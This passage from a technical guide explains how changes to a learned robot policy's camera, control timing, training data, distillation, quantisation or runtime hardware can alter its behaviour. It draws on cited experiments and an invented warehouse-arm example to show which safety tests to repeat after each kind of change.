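The next test replays recorded scenes. The recordings show the view through the old lens, so the integrator can't feed them to the policy unchanged. The team can shrink them by 4% to imitate the new lens, but this leaves a thin empty border where the new camera would see more. It is better to set out 50 of the recorded box arrangements again, photograph them with the new camera and compare the policy's first action chunk with the one it produced before. If the two chunks would send the arm to points more than 1 cm apart, the team investigates before letting it move.

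The integrator then sweeps the camera's pose, because no technician will mount it perfectly and the mount may slip later. The team moves the camera in small steps, in simulation first and then on the fenced arm at reduced speed. It measures every step from the original position, not from the previous one. Sideways shifts might give these results in 100 trials each:

| Camera shift | Safe successes | Unsafe trials |
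|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 80 | 6 |
| 5 mm | 80 | 5 |
| 10 mm | 78 | 6 |
| 20 mm | 71 | 11 |
| 40 mm | 52 | 9 |

Moving the camera by 10 mm still meets the plan's criteria of at least 77 safe successes and at most 6 unsafe trials. A limit of 5 mm leaves some room for error. Unsafe trials are most common at 20 mm, where the arm still reaches the boxes but clips their edges. At 40 mm it more often misses them altogether, so a team that tested only a large shift would underestimate the danger of a medium one.

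The sweep should also cover tilts of 1° to 5° and a few combinations, such as a shifted camera under dim lights. The wrist camera needs finer steps. The number of trials per step depends on how small a regression the team wants to detect. After the sweep, software can check a few painted marks on the conveyor frame every morning and raise an alarm if they have moved in the picture by more than the limit.

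If the camera only guides picking, the integrator confirms that no safety function uses its images. If it also measures how far away people are, the team places a dummy at measured distances, in the middle and at the edges of the picture, standing and crouching, in daylight and at night. The team uses the largest overestimate because, in an average, short readings would cancel long ones. If the worst reading puts the dummy 6 cm too far away, the integrator adds at least 6 cm to the distance at which the arm must stop.

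## How far a change of control rate or delay moves behaviour

A robot with the same weights, camera and calibration can still move differently because its commands arrive faster or later than they did in training. A new computer or a background program that takes up processor time can cause this.

### Four timing quantities

Engineers often give a robot's speed of operation in hertz (Hz, times per second) without saying what they are counting. Four quantities matter, and each affects the motion differently. The values for the warehouse arm are invented.

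| Quantity | What it measures | Warehouse arm | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor rate | New images per second | 30 | The policy misjudges how fast things move |
| Inference rate | New action chunks per second | 2 | The arm follows each chunk for a longer or shorter time |
| Control rate | Commands executed per second | 10 | The arm moves faster or slower |
| End-to-end latency | Time from image to the motion based on it | 0.2 s | The arm responds to an older scene |

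A fast model doesn't guarantee low latency. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed several policies on one workstation. π0.5 computed 9.7 action chunks a second, and the paper's own smaller model computed 163. These figures leave out the camera, the preprocessing and the link to the robot, which can take longer than the model. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) measured about 40 milliseconds (ms) of latency on a robot arm, with 35 ms from the camera and preprocessing and 5 ms from the model.

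Raising a policy's decision rate doesn't make the robot's sensors or other components run faster. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) describes two mobile robots whose laser scanners delivered 34.2 scans a second. The researchers ran the robots' policy at 20 to 120 decisions a second. At 120, it made three or four decisions on each scan, so most decisions used no new information about what was nearby.

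Delay also depends on where the model runs. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives estimates for π0. With a data-centre chip near the robot, the delay is 27.8 ms over 5G and 73.0 ms over 4G. With a slow cloud service over 4G, it is 273.4 ms, enough time for 13 commands at 50 a second. A drop from 5G to 4G could therefore more than double the delay without any change to the robot. The estimates may be optimistic. The one for a consumer graphics card is 31.1 ms, but *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) puts π0 at about 100 ms on that kind of hardware. An integrator therefore has to measure the delay on the actual robot.

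### How the control rate changes speed

Many policies output displacements, such as "move 10 mm left from here". If the arm completes each step, then:

speed = step length × control rate

At 10 commands a second, 10 mm steps move the arm at 0.10 m/s. Suppose the customer wants more boxes per hour and a technician raises the control rate to 15 commands a second. The arm now moves at 0.15 m/s. Its kinetic energy rises by a factor of 2.25, as it did when the integrator raised the speed limit by half, although the model's weights are unchanged. The braking distance grows by the same factor if the arm brakes equally hard.

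A limit on step length doesn't stop a robot from moving faster when its control rate rises. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space*, took 120 mm/s as their safe speed, which at 60 commands a second means at most 2 mm per step. At 120 commands a second, the same 2 mm limit would allow 240 mm/s. They warn that a robot can exceed its motors' limits and become unsafe if it executes a low-rate policy's actions at a higher rate.

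How much a timing change matters depends on what the numbers in a command mean:

| Action format | Control rate rises from 10 to 15 | One command gets lost | One command runs twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm displacement | 50% faster | Arm ends 10 mm short | Arm goes 10 mm too far |
| Absolute target | 50% faster | Next target corrects the position | Arm pauses for one step |
| Target with a time | Same speed | Controller fills the gap | No effect |

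Zhang and Deng explain that a displacement is measured from the arm's current position, so a lag or slip shifts every later target. An absolute target is a fixed point in space, so a lag or slip doesn't move it, but the arm still moves through a series of these targets faster if they arrive faster, unless each target also specifies when the arm should reach it.

*ODE Policy* (2026) uses a policy that describes a path in continuous time, from which the robot can read as many points as it needs. The policy was trained at 20 commands a second and succeeded in 94.8% of trials at that rate, 93.3% at 40 and 92.5% at 80. It took the same time to finish at all three rates.

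Sending commands less often can also cause failures. In the robot benchmark *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), the simulated arm completes only about 17% of each requested displacement at 20 commands a second. Policies trained at that rate therefore learn to request close to the 5 cm maximum, which moves the arm about 0.9 cm. At 5 commands a second, the arm completes about 64%, or 3.2 cm. Its average speed is about the same, but it moves almost four times as far on each command and overshoots, and the error builds up over each chunk of commands. The policies' success rates fell by roughly four-fifths. OpenVLA-OFT recovered to about 80% of its normal success rate when it received new images as often as before.

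Very frequent commands can make an arm shake. *Tune to Learn* (2026) examined policies transferred from simulation to a real robot, across many controller gain settings. Shaking caused failure in 21.8% of cases at 100 commands a second and 5.0% at 10. With more time between commands, the joints settle before the policy reacts again.

*FreeSpeed* (2026), which presents a way to run policies faster without retraining, reports evidence that changing the step length disrupts a policy more around turns than along straight segments. A speed test that uses only straight reaches could therefore miss the disruption.

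### Old images and jumps between chunks

A robot that executes action chunks can either wait for the model to compute the next one (synchronous execution) or keep following the current chunk in the meantime (asynchronous execution). Continuing avoids the pauses that waiting causes, but the image used to compute the new chunk is out of date by the time the chunk is ready.

*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example of the second method. The policy predicts actions in chunks of 12, the robot executes 8 from each chunk, and computing a chunk takes as long as executing 4 actions. The computer uses an image from step 5 to compute a new chunk while the robot executes actions 5 to 8 of the old one. The first 4 actions in the new chunk are too late to use, so the robot skips them and executes actions 9 to 16.

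Action 16 therefore depends on an image that is 11 steps old, or 0.55 seconds at 20 commands a second. If someone reaches in just after step 5, the policy can't respond until action 17. With a faster computer that needed only one step, action 16 could depend on an image from step 8, which would be 8 steps old. With a slower computer that needed 8 steps, only 4 of the 12 predictions would still be usable, so the robot would run out of actions and have to stop until the next chunk was ready.

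The arm can also jump when it switches chunks, because the policy computes each chunk from different images and the chunks may not agree. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured the gap between the last action of one chunk and the first usable action of the next. It averaged 5.6 mm for π0.5 and 15.0 mm for OpenVLA-OFT. At 60 commands a second, the arm would have to move at 0.9 m/s to cross a 15 mm gap in one command, more than seven times their safe speed, although the motors may not fully follow the command. Their method for training and joining chunks reduced the gaps to 4.1 mm and 4.9 mm.

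Such smoothing software has its own timing settings. *χ0* (Yu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) blends the old chunk into the new one and discards outdated commands, up to a fixed number. If a slower computer caused more commands than that to become outdated, the arm would start each chunk with commands meant for an earlier moment. Anyone who replaces the computer therefore also needs to check the smoothing settings.

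Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *React When You Need To*, tested how this affects a person near the robot. Their real arm had to pick up a cube and carry it past a person's hand, which either stayed still or kept moving into the arm's path. The arm executed 30 commands a second from chunks of 50 actions. They varied how long the software waited after computing one chunk before starting on the next. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts.

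| Wait before computing the next chunk | Picks up the cube (hand still) | Avoids the moving hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 95% |
| 0.17 s | 30% | 90% |
| 0.83 s | 100% | 0% |
| 1.50 s | 100% | 0% |

Short waits caused frequent switching between chunks, which disturbed the fine movements of the grasp. When the waits were long, the arm kept following a path computed before the hand moved.

An integrator who raised the wait from 0.17 to 0.83 seconds to fix bad grasps would see picking success rise from 30% to 100%. If nobody put a hand near the arm during the tests, the integrator would not notice that it had stopped avoiding obstacles. In the plan for the warehouse arm, changing how much of a chunk the arm executes was a routine adjustment as long as it stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. These results are a good reason to test both ends of that range with a moving obstacle.

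Wu and colleagues' own method starts a new computation early when a small network detects a relevant change in the image. With this method, the robot picked up the cube and avoided the moving hand in every attempt. But the small network is another learned component, and its detection threshold also needs change control.

### Limits that the robot breaks between checks

Many robots also have software limits, such as a boundary that the gripper must not cross. The program checks the limit at regular intervals and holds the command constant in between, so the arm can pass one check and break the limit before the next.

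Suppose the program checks ten times a second. The gripper is 8 mm from the boundary, moving towards it at 0.15 m/s, and passes the check. It travels 15 mm before the next one and ends up 7 mm over the line. To prevent this, the program has to act while the gripper is still some distance away:

margin = speed × period + ½ × acceleration × period²

The second term allows for the arm speeding up between checks. With an acceleration of up to 2 m/s², the margin is 15 + 10 = 25 mm at ten checks a second. If someone halves the checking rate to free up the processor, the margin becomes 30 + 40 = 70 mm. Latency and braking distance add to this. An independent safety controller also has a checking period, which forms part of the reaction time in the separation-distance formula.

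*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) derives a more general margin. A control barrier function is a number that stays positive while the robot is inside its safe region, and the controller limits how fast that number may fall. If the controller acts only at intervals, it needs a stricter limit. One version of the extra margin is:

margin = (l₁ × Δ ÷ l₂) × (e^(l₂T) − 1)

T is the sampling period and Δ is the fastest rate at which the robot's state can change. The constants l₁ and l₂ describe how sensitive the safety condition and the robot's dynamics are to changes in that state. The margin grows faster than T. If l₂ is 2 per second, doubling T from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds multiplies the margin by 2.2.

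*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) calculated margins for periods from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds and also found that they grew with the period. A large margin reduces the arm's working space, since the arm has to stay further from the boundary even when it could safely go closer. The method also requires a known upper limit on the period. If the computer occasionally takes 0.3 seconds to complete a check, a margin calculated for 0.1 seconds no longer guarantees safety.

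### Experiments with added delay

Yin and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and ran them on a Universal Robots arm that inserted pegs, twisted table legs into place and assembled a drawer. The policy sent 10 commands a second, and motion was smooth at the usual latency of about 40 ms. When they raised the model's computing time from 5 to 60 ms, the arm jittered and performance fell substantially, but they don't report the new success rates.

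If the other delays stayed the same, the total delay was then about 95 ms. That is still shorter than the 100 ms between commands, so a log that recorded only the control rate could have looked normal.

The policy was never trained with varying delay. It also relied on small, quick corrections while parts were touching, which may explain why 55 ms mattered so much.

Wang, Clark and Song (2026) compared tasks directly in *Chronos Policy*. Their policy receives the time each sensor reading was taken and the time each action should happen. They tested it against an ordinary policy, which knows only the order of images and actions. In one simulated task, the robot picked objects off a conveyor whose speed varied. Each result comes from 450 trials.

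| Timing | Ordinary policy | Policy with times |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 73.1% | 82.0% |
| 0 to 100 ms of added delay | 14.2% | 83.1% |
| 0 to 200 ms of added delay | 1.8% | 76.4% |
| Varying camera rate, 0 to 50 ms of sensor delay | 15.6% | 77.6% |

A policy can estimate how fast an object is moving from how far it shifts between two images, as long as the interval between images stays the same. A box on a belt moving at 0.4 m/s shifts 2 cm between images when the camera takes 20 images a second. If the camera drops to 10 images a second, the box shifts 4 cm, and a policy that assumes the old rate would estimate its speed as 0.8 m/s.

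Delay mattered much less when nothing moved on its own. Across six such tasks, the ordinary policy averaged 76% with normal timing, 75% with delays of up to 100 ms and 68% with delays of up to 200 ms. Its average fell to 44% when the sensors ran at between 1 and 50 readings a second with up to 100 ms of delay. Camera timing can therefore matter more than model timing, even when the object is stationary.

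On a real arm, delays of up to 200 ms reduced the ordinary policy's score for inserting a peg from 95% to 45%. The score of the policy with times fell from 100% to 75%, so even a policy designed for varying delays can still be affected by them. Each result comes from only ten trials, which leaves the exact size of the drops uncertain.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) measured how smoothly a robot moved as well as whether it succeeded. When sorting weights on a conveyor, the robot succeeded in all 50 trials with 100 ms of added delay and in 40 of 50 with 400 ms. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 0.75 to 1.28 m/s³. At 300 ms, jerk had risen by a third but 45 of 50 trials succeeded, so a team that counts only successes could overlook rougher motion.

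None of these experiments measured how hard the robot would hit a person. Wu and colleagues came closest by recording contact with a moving hand. The other experiments show that timing alone can change where an arm moves and how smoothly. After a change of timing, as after a change of camera, earlier safety tests may therefore no longer apply.

### A regression procedure for a timing change

Suppose the integrator replaces the computer that runs the warehouse policy. The figures below are invented.

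Testing starts with measuring latency over a full working shift, including periods when backups or updates compete for the processor. The software records when the camera took each image and when the motors received the first command based on it. The camera and motors have to use the same clock. The joint sensors show how much later the arm moved.

| Time from image to command | Old computer | New computer |
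|---|---|---|
| Median | 150 ms | 90 ms |
| 99% of responses within | 190 ms | 160 ms |
| 99.9% of responses within | 205 ms | 420 ms |
| Slowest response | 210 ms | 640 ms |

The new computer has a lower median response time, but one response in a thousand takes more than 420 ms. The arm requests two chunks a second, so this happens about once every eight minutes. The plan for the arm allows no response slower than 300 ms, so the new computer fails, although a comparison of medians alone would have shown an improvement.

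The integrator traces the slow responses to a backup program and moves that program to another machine. The team then checks the control rate by sending the same recorded commands through the old and new computers, with the arm behind a fence, and comparing the gripper's speed. If the new computer sends commands 50% faster, the team finds out before the policy takes control.

Next, the team deliberately adds delay to measure how much the policy tolerates. In simulation, *VLALagBench* (2026) converts delay into control steps, so 100 ms at 20 commands a second becomes two steps. During those steps, the simulated arm should hold still or continue with its old chunk, whichever the real arm does. The benchmark also extends each task's deadline by the time spent waiting, so a robot doesn't fail merely because the delay used up its time.

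The team repeats the test on the fenced arm with steady delays and with delays that vary at random. Some trials should include boxes on a moving belt and a padded dummy hand that enters the arm's path. A force sensor under the boxes records how hard the gripper presses. With 100 trials per row, the results might be:

| Total delay | Safe successes | Unsafe trials | Peak speed | Peak contact force |
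|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ms | 80 | 5 | 0.60 m/s | 48 N |
| 200 ms | 79 | 6 | 0.62 m/s | 52 N |
| 400 ms | 74 | 8 | 0.66 m/s | 71 N |
| Random, 90 to 400 ms | 77 | 11 | 0.88 m/s | 94 N |

The random delay is the most dangerous, although the arm still meets the plan's requirement of 77 safe successes. The smoothing software is designed for a roughly constant delay, so the arm jumps when one chunk arrives much later than the last. These jumps show up as higher speed and contact force.

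The integrator sets a limit of 200 ms and programs the arm to slow to a halt if a new chunk takes longer. This stop needs its own trials with a full load.

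## How far a change of weights, training data or numerical precision moves behaviour

A developer can change the model by training it on more data, copying it into a smaller network or storing its numbers less precisely. The new version may succeed more often on average and still fail in situations the old one handled.

Suppose the warehouse team runs both versions of a policy in the same 100 scenes, each with its own arrangement of boxes, lights and obstacles. The old version succeeds in 85 scenes and the new one in 90.

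| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeded | 79 | 6 |
| Old version failed | 11 | 4 |

The six scenes at the top right are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, a study of language models, calculate their rate as:

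negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ cases the old version got right

In this example, the rate is 6 out of 85, or about 7%. In one of the six, a padded dummy stands beside the conveyor and the new policy swings a box into the dummy. The 11 newly solved scenes, mostly boxes lying at odd angles, don't make up for that.

Robots also produce apparent flips by chance. If an unchanged policy had an 85% chance of success in every scene and ran twice through 100 scenes, it would succeed the first time and fail the second in about 100 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 13 of them. Real scenes vary in difficulty, which lowers the number, but the team still has to repeat each flipped scene several times with both versions. A drop from ten successes in ten runs with the old version to two with the new one would be a regression, while a drop from eight to seven would probably be noise.

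### A changed data mix

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error over the whole data mix. New data therefore changes how training balances errors across all cases, including those the new data doesn't contain.

The largest robot experiment on this question is Toyota Research Institute's *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which trained 89 VLAs and ran them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. The baseline learned only from 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robot. Other versions also learned from questions about images, written descriptions of robot movements, recordings of other robots, or videos of people.

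None of these additions produced a statistically significant change in average success on 13 simulated tasks that the training data covered. Differences appeared on 8 new tasks, in scenes with altered lighting, textures or cameras, and in how well real robots followed instructions. A version that combined all the useful additions succeeded in 72.6% of trials on the new tasks, which Lin and colleagues report as a 36.4% improvement on the baseline. One addition, a compressed code for the robot's own actions, worsened performance on new tasks.

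A warehouse team that tested only its usual boxes could therefore find no difference between two data mixes, then see the robot behave differently when a customer sends a new kind of box. Most of the differences in this study were improvements. Lin and colleagues measured task completion rather than collisions or force, and they compared averages, so an unchanged score on the familiar tasks could include new failures offset by new successes.

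The effect of adding training data is hard to predict from the recipe alone. Action codes extracted from video helped when the developers had little data from their own robot, but the benefit faded as they added more of that data. Recordings of other robots helped most when the developers used them only in the first of two training phases. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a paper on preserving a VLA's general visual abilities, reports a result that conflicts with Lin's. Training one model only on robot data cut its score on a test of recognising objects in images from 88.87% to 0.04%, and mixing in an equal amount of general image questions didn't prevent the drop. In Lin's experiments, mixing in such questions preserved general visual abilities.

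Some additions to the training data raise a robot's success rate but also change how it moves. When Yu and colleagues added recordings of people correcting a policy's mistakes, their clothes-folding robots succeeded more often but also retried more often. Each retry by the warehouse arm would be another approach to a box that someone may by then be reaching for.

Yu and colleagues also made policies by averaging. They trained separate networks on parts of the data and combined their weights:

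merged weights = α₁ × weights₁ + α₂ × weights₂ + …

The shares α add up to 1. Changing one share changes nearly every weight in the model without any new data or training, so a change form that covered only training data would not record it.

Training with the same data and settings still gives different weights if the developer changes the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the examples. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, changing only the seed produced large differences in success. So to find out whether a data mix caused a regression, a developer has to train several policies on each mix. If the team only has to approve a release, it can test the one checkpoint it plans to install.

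### Fine-tuning on new tasks

When a developer fine-tunes a policy only on new tasks, the training doesn't penalise errors on old ones, so the policy can lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In a severe example from *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), the policy reached 93% success on the new tasks, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and to zero on six of them.

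The usual remedy is to mix old data with the new. *RECALL* (2026) compared this with training on the new data alone, in simulation, where the new data were recordings of robots recovering from mistakes. After training only on the new recordings, the best policy succeeded in 56.4% of trials on tasks it was supposed to retain. With the old data mixed in, the figure was 95.6%. On the tasks that the recordings were meant to improve, the success rate was 49.2% with the mixture and 0.4% with the new recordings alone.

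Forgetting also depends on the training method. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when developers trained a policy on one set of real demonstrations after another. It also cites work in which policies trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts kept most of their skills. A fine-tuning plan can therefore help an engineer judge the risk of forgetting, but it won't show which old skills will survive.

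*Teach and Grow* (2026) calls the full round of tests that follows retraining a "retraining tax". The paper proposes building robots from separate skills to reduce this testing, although someone would still have to test how the skills work together.

### Dangerous instructions

Fine-tuning can also make a robot more dangerous without making it less skilled. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmless tasks with dangerous ones that need nearly the same movement, such as pushing an object into an empty slot or into a power socket. Policies trained only on the harmless tasks completed more of both kinds as training went on. The earlier versions had seemed safer because they were less capable.

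The same thing happened when a real robot arm running π0 was tested with a soft mannequin and other safe stand-ins. It completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When asked to hand a dangerous object to a baby, it did so in 82 of 100 trials.

Chen and colleagues then trained another version with an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the arm approaches the object and returns to its starting position. This version completed 47.4% of the harmless tasks and 0.4% of the dangerous ones. If a developer later dropped the refusal demonstrations to shorten training, the completion rate for dangerous tasks could rise a hundredfold, yet a test with only harmless instructions would show almost no change.

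Counting only completed harms also understates the problem, because a clumsy robot may carry out most of a dangerous action and then drop the object. In simulation, π0 without refusal training completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before harm in 61% of trials. With refusal training, the figures were 4% and 6%. The remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that looked or sounded alike, so tests should include such pairs.

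Training can also improve safety in ways that success rates don't show. In one experiment, *SafeVLA-Bench* took a policy that already succeeded in nearly every trial and trained it on pairs of successful trials, using only safety labels. The policy became safer.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns only from the situations where the developer shows it the teacher's actions, so it may copy some behaviour well and lose the rest.

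In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) removed 92% of the weights from the part of a small simulated car's policy that chooses speed and steering. The car then failed all five of their driving tests, which ranged from plain lane following to a route with pedestrians and a stop sign.

A smaller student network distilled from the original policy on situations from the hardest route passed both stop-sign tests but failed the other three, including plain lane following. A second student, trained on situations from all five routes, passed every test. The teacher, training method and amount of training were the same, so the choice of practice situations determined which abilities came back. If a developer distils the warehouse policy using only recordings of heavy boxes, a reviewer should expect trouble with light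 ones.

### Quantisation

Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow 256 evenly spaced values about 0.008 apart, while 4 bits allow 16, about 0.13 apart. Software rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. Some methods also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes from each image.

*VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in 94,574 simulated trials. The table shows success on one set of ten tabletop tasks, with about 200 trials per figure.

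| Model | Original precision | 8-bit weights | 8-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.0% | 97.5% | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| π0 | 84.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 97.9% |

A numerical format that is harmless for π0.5 reduces OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 13.0%. Xu and colleagues traced the damage to OpenVLA-OFT's last layer, which outputs the movement and contains only 28,672 weights. Leaving that layer at its original precision raised the success rate to 97.5%. Output layers are not always this sensitive, since π0.5 tolerated rounding in its own.

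The combined effect of rounding different parts isn't the sum of their separate effects either. In π0.5, rounding two groups of layers to 4 bits lowered the success rate by 1.0 and 5.5 percentage points separately, but by 97.5 points together. Rounding still more layers then raised it from 7.0% to 70.5%. An impact analysis of one component at a time would have missed both results. These extreme interactions came from a crude rounding method, and adjusting that method with data from two trials removed them.

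Results in simulation predicted performance on the real arm poorly. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, π0.5 succeeded in at least 96.5% of simulated trials on every set of tasks, but in only 22% and 32% of trials on two real tasks. OpenVLA-OFT performed badly in simulation with 8-bit weights and activations, but succeeded in 86% and 70% of trials on the real arm. Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned both models separately for the real robot, which may explain why the real results differed from the simulated ones. As with camera changes, a result for one checkpoint is weak evidence about another.

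Lower precision can also change a robot's timing. *Physical AI* reports real-robot results for the original OpenVLA, with 80 trials per setting. Success was 71.3% at 16 bits, 71.9% at 4 bits and 58.1% at 8 bits. The model's developers attributed the 8-bit result to slower computation, although chance may account for part of the gap. Xu and colleagues found that every quantised version they timed was slower than the original. One 8-bit method cut memory use from 15 to 9 gigabytes but raised the time to compute an action chunk from 140 to 380 ms, which would exceed the 300 ms limit in the warehouse plan.

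Most of these figures measure only success. Irfan and colleagues also checked collisions, distance from pedestrians and obedience to stop signs. They converted their distilled driving network to 8 bits in two ways. One version stopped correctly at the line but, in most trials of the simpler stop-sign test, never drove on. The other drove through the line in 4 of 8 trials of that test and in 7 of 8 trials of the harder one. The distilled network at 16 bits and the original large network at 8 bits both passed every test.

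The network was tiny and each test had only eight trials, so the failure rates may not apply to a VLA. A warehouse team still has good reason to test whether a quantised policy pauses when it should and resumes properly afterwards. Freezing is usually a safe failure, unlike running a stop line.

Evidence on how quantisation affects refusals comes from language models. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which quantised models refused fewer harmful requests while their scores on ability tests stayed about the same. *Silent Alarm* (2026), on how language models recognise danger, notes that quantisation can strengthen refusals, and that using fewer bits doesn't always make a model less safe. A robot that refuses by moving its arm back to the start may respond differently to quantisation, so the team should repeat its tests with dangerous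 instructions after quantising the policy.

### The same weights on a new library or chip

Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. *EigenAI* (2026), a paper on making model outputs repeatable, explains that chip generations, mathematics libraries and inference software (the programs that run a trained model) can all change the order or the rounding.

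These differences are often harmless. *CT-VAM* (2026) moved a robot policy from a desktop graphics card to a small onboard computer with new inference software and found that the policy's numerical behaviour stayed the same. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) made the same kind of move for a small drone and also reduced the policy's precision to 8 bits. In simulation, the new version succeeded about as often as the original. Replaying images from earlier flights through the installed program also produced matching actions, a check that a team can repeat before each flight.

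But similar outputs don't guarantee similar behaviour. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) compared a small VLA under two kinds of inference software. An early version of the conversion from one to the other split the written instruction into the wrong units. The converted model's actions had a similarity of about 0.98 to the original's at each step, where 1 means the same direction, but it failed every task.

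Irfan and colleagues judged driving policies by how closely they copied the original's actions, and found that this could make a policy look better or worse than it was. The version that drove through stop lines scored better than the one that froze, and a version that passed every driving test would have been rejected. *ASENA* (2026) compared 8-bit and 16-bit predictions for a humanoid's navigation on 256 inputs, and notes that navigation success needs separate trials.

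Some differences in behaviour are hard to explain even after testing. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes software that runs eleven VLAs on many kinds of processor. One of the VLAs scored lower on a set of simulated tasks than in its published results, and the developers had not found the cause. The published results may have come from a different checkpoint or test procedure, so a team moving its own policy to a new system should first test it on the old one, then repeat the same test on the new one.

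### Predicting which cases will regress

Testing would take much less work if a developer could predict the negative flips. Sheng and Lu tried to predict them for five updates within families of language models. Each update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, where the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those.

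Of the possible warning signs tested, the new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions. The amount by which the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often with programming. No single sign worked best for every task and update, and combining them rarely helped.

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, studied text classifiers after retraining, distillation and quantisation. They made small changes to the texts that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding spaces, and found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but among texts that both versions classified correctly, the share that passed the added-spaces test fell from 69% to 45%.

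These rates don't apply to robots. Sheng and Lu's models always gave the same answer to the same input, while a robot's result varies between runs and each action changes its next image. Many robot policies also output movements without the word probabilities that some of these warning signs need. Quantisation caused only one of the 16 regressions in the classifiers, yet it completely disabled some of Xu's robot policies. The method is more useful than the rates. For example, a warehouse team can move a box by 1 cm, which shouldn't matter, and check whether each version still handles it safely.

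### What to retest after a model change

An engineer can reject a training data mix by reviewing its contents, for instance because it leaves out the old tasks or the refusal demonstrations. Approving a mix requires testing the resulting weights, since the same added data helped in one training recipe and had no effect in another.

| Change | What to check before testing | What to test |
|---|---|---|
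| Data mix, fine-tuning or merging | Old tasks and refusals are still in the data | Old tasks, unfamiliar boxes and dangerous instructions |
| New random seed | The recipe really is the same | The same full set |
| Distillation | Practice data cover every task | The same full set, plus pausing and resuming |
| Lower precision | Which layers and activations the software rounds | The same full set on the real robot, plus timing |
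| New library or chip | Outputs match exactly on recorded inputs | If they match, timing and a short set of live picks; otherwise, as for lower precision |

A robot therefore needs retesting, even if its weights are identical, whenever the commands that reach its motors or their timing could differ. The live picks are worthwhile even when the recorded outputs match, because the recordings may bypass the software that prepares images and instructions. A fault as severe as the wrongly split instruction would show up quickly. If a policy normally succeeds on 85% of picks, it would fail all five by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of five picks.

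## Whether an independent safety layer contains these changes

A new camera, computer or set of weights can make a robot move differently. On the safety-function view, people nearby are still safe because an independent layer slows or stops the arm whatever the policy outputs. This holds only if the layer limits the kind of harm in question and its settings still match the robot.

### How a simple controller overrides a learned one

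Qin and colleagues trace their safety software to the Simplex architecture. In this design, a learned policy drives the robot most of the time, while a monitor checks the robot's state many times a second. If a safety condition fails, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller, which might do nothing but brake. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup because both are short programs, and they don't have to verify the policy.

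The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. If the arm needs 15 cm to stop and the monitor waits until the gripper is 5 cm from someone's shoulder, switching controllers won't prevent contact. The monitor must therefore calculate, at every check, where the robot would stop if it started braking now. That position depends on the robot's speed, load and brakes, but not on the policy's weights.

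Some layers slow the arm before stopping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an inner protective zone and an outer warning zone. The arm runs at full speed when both are empty and stops when someone enters the inner one. In between:

speed = full speed × (distance to person − inner boundary) ÷ (outer boundary − inner boundary)

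With boundaries at 1.2 m and 2.2 m, a person 1.7 m away halves the arm's speed.

A safety filter alters the command itself. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) tests filters that search for a command close to the requested one that still keeps the arm a minimum distance from the person. In a simulated run of 15,000 seconds, the arm completed 994 laps of its task under one of these filters, compared with 41 under a conventional layer that only slows or stops the arm. That filter also pushed the arm a long way off its path, where a real arm might hit a shelf or a fixture. Another version, which limited these detours, reduced the average path error by 63%.

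How much a safety layer slows production depends heavily on its design and on how often people come close. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that a stop zone recalculated ten times a second lengthened production time by only 11%. A company whose arm keeps stopping has a strong incentive to loosen the layer's settings.

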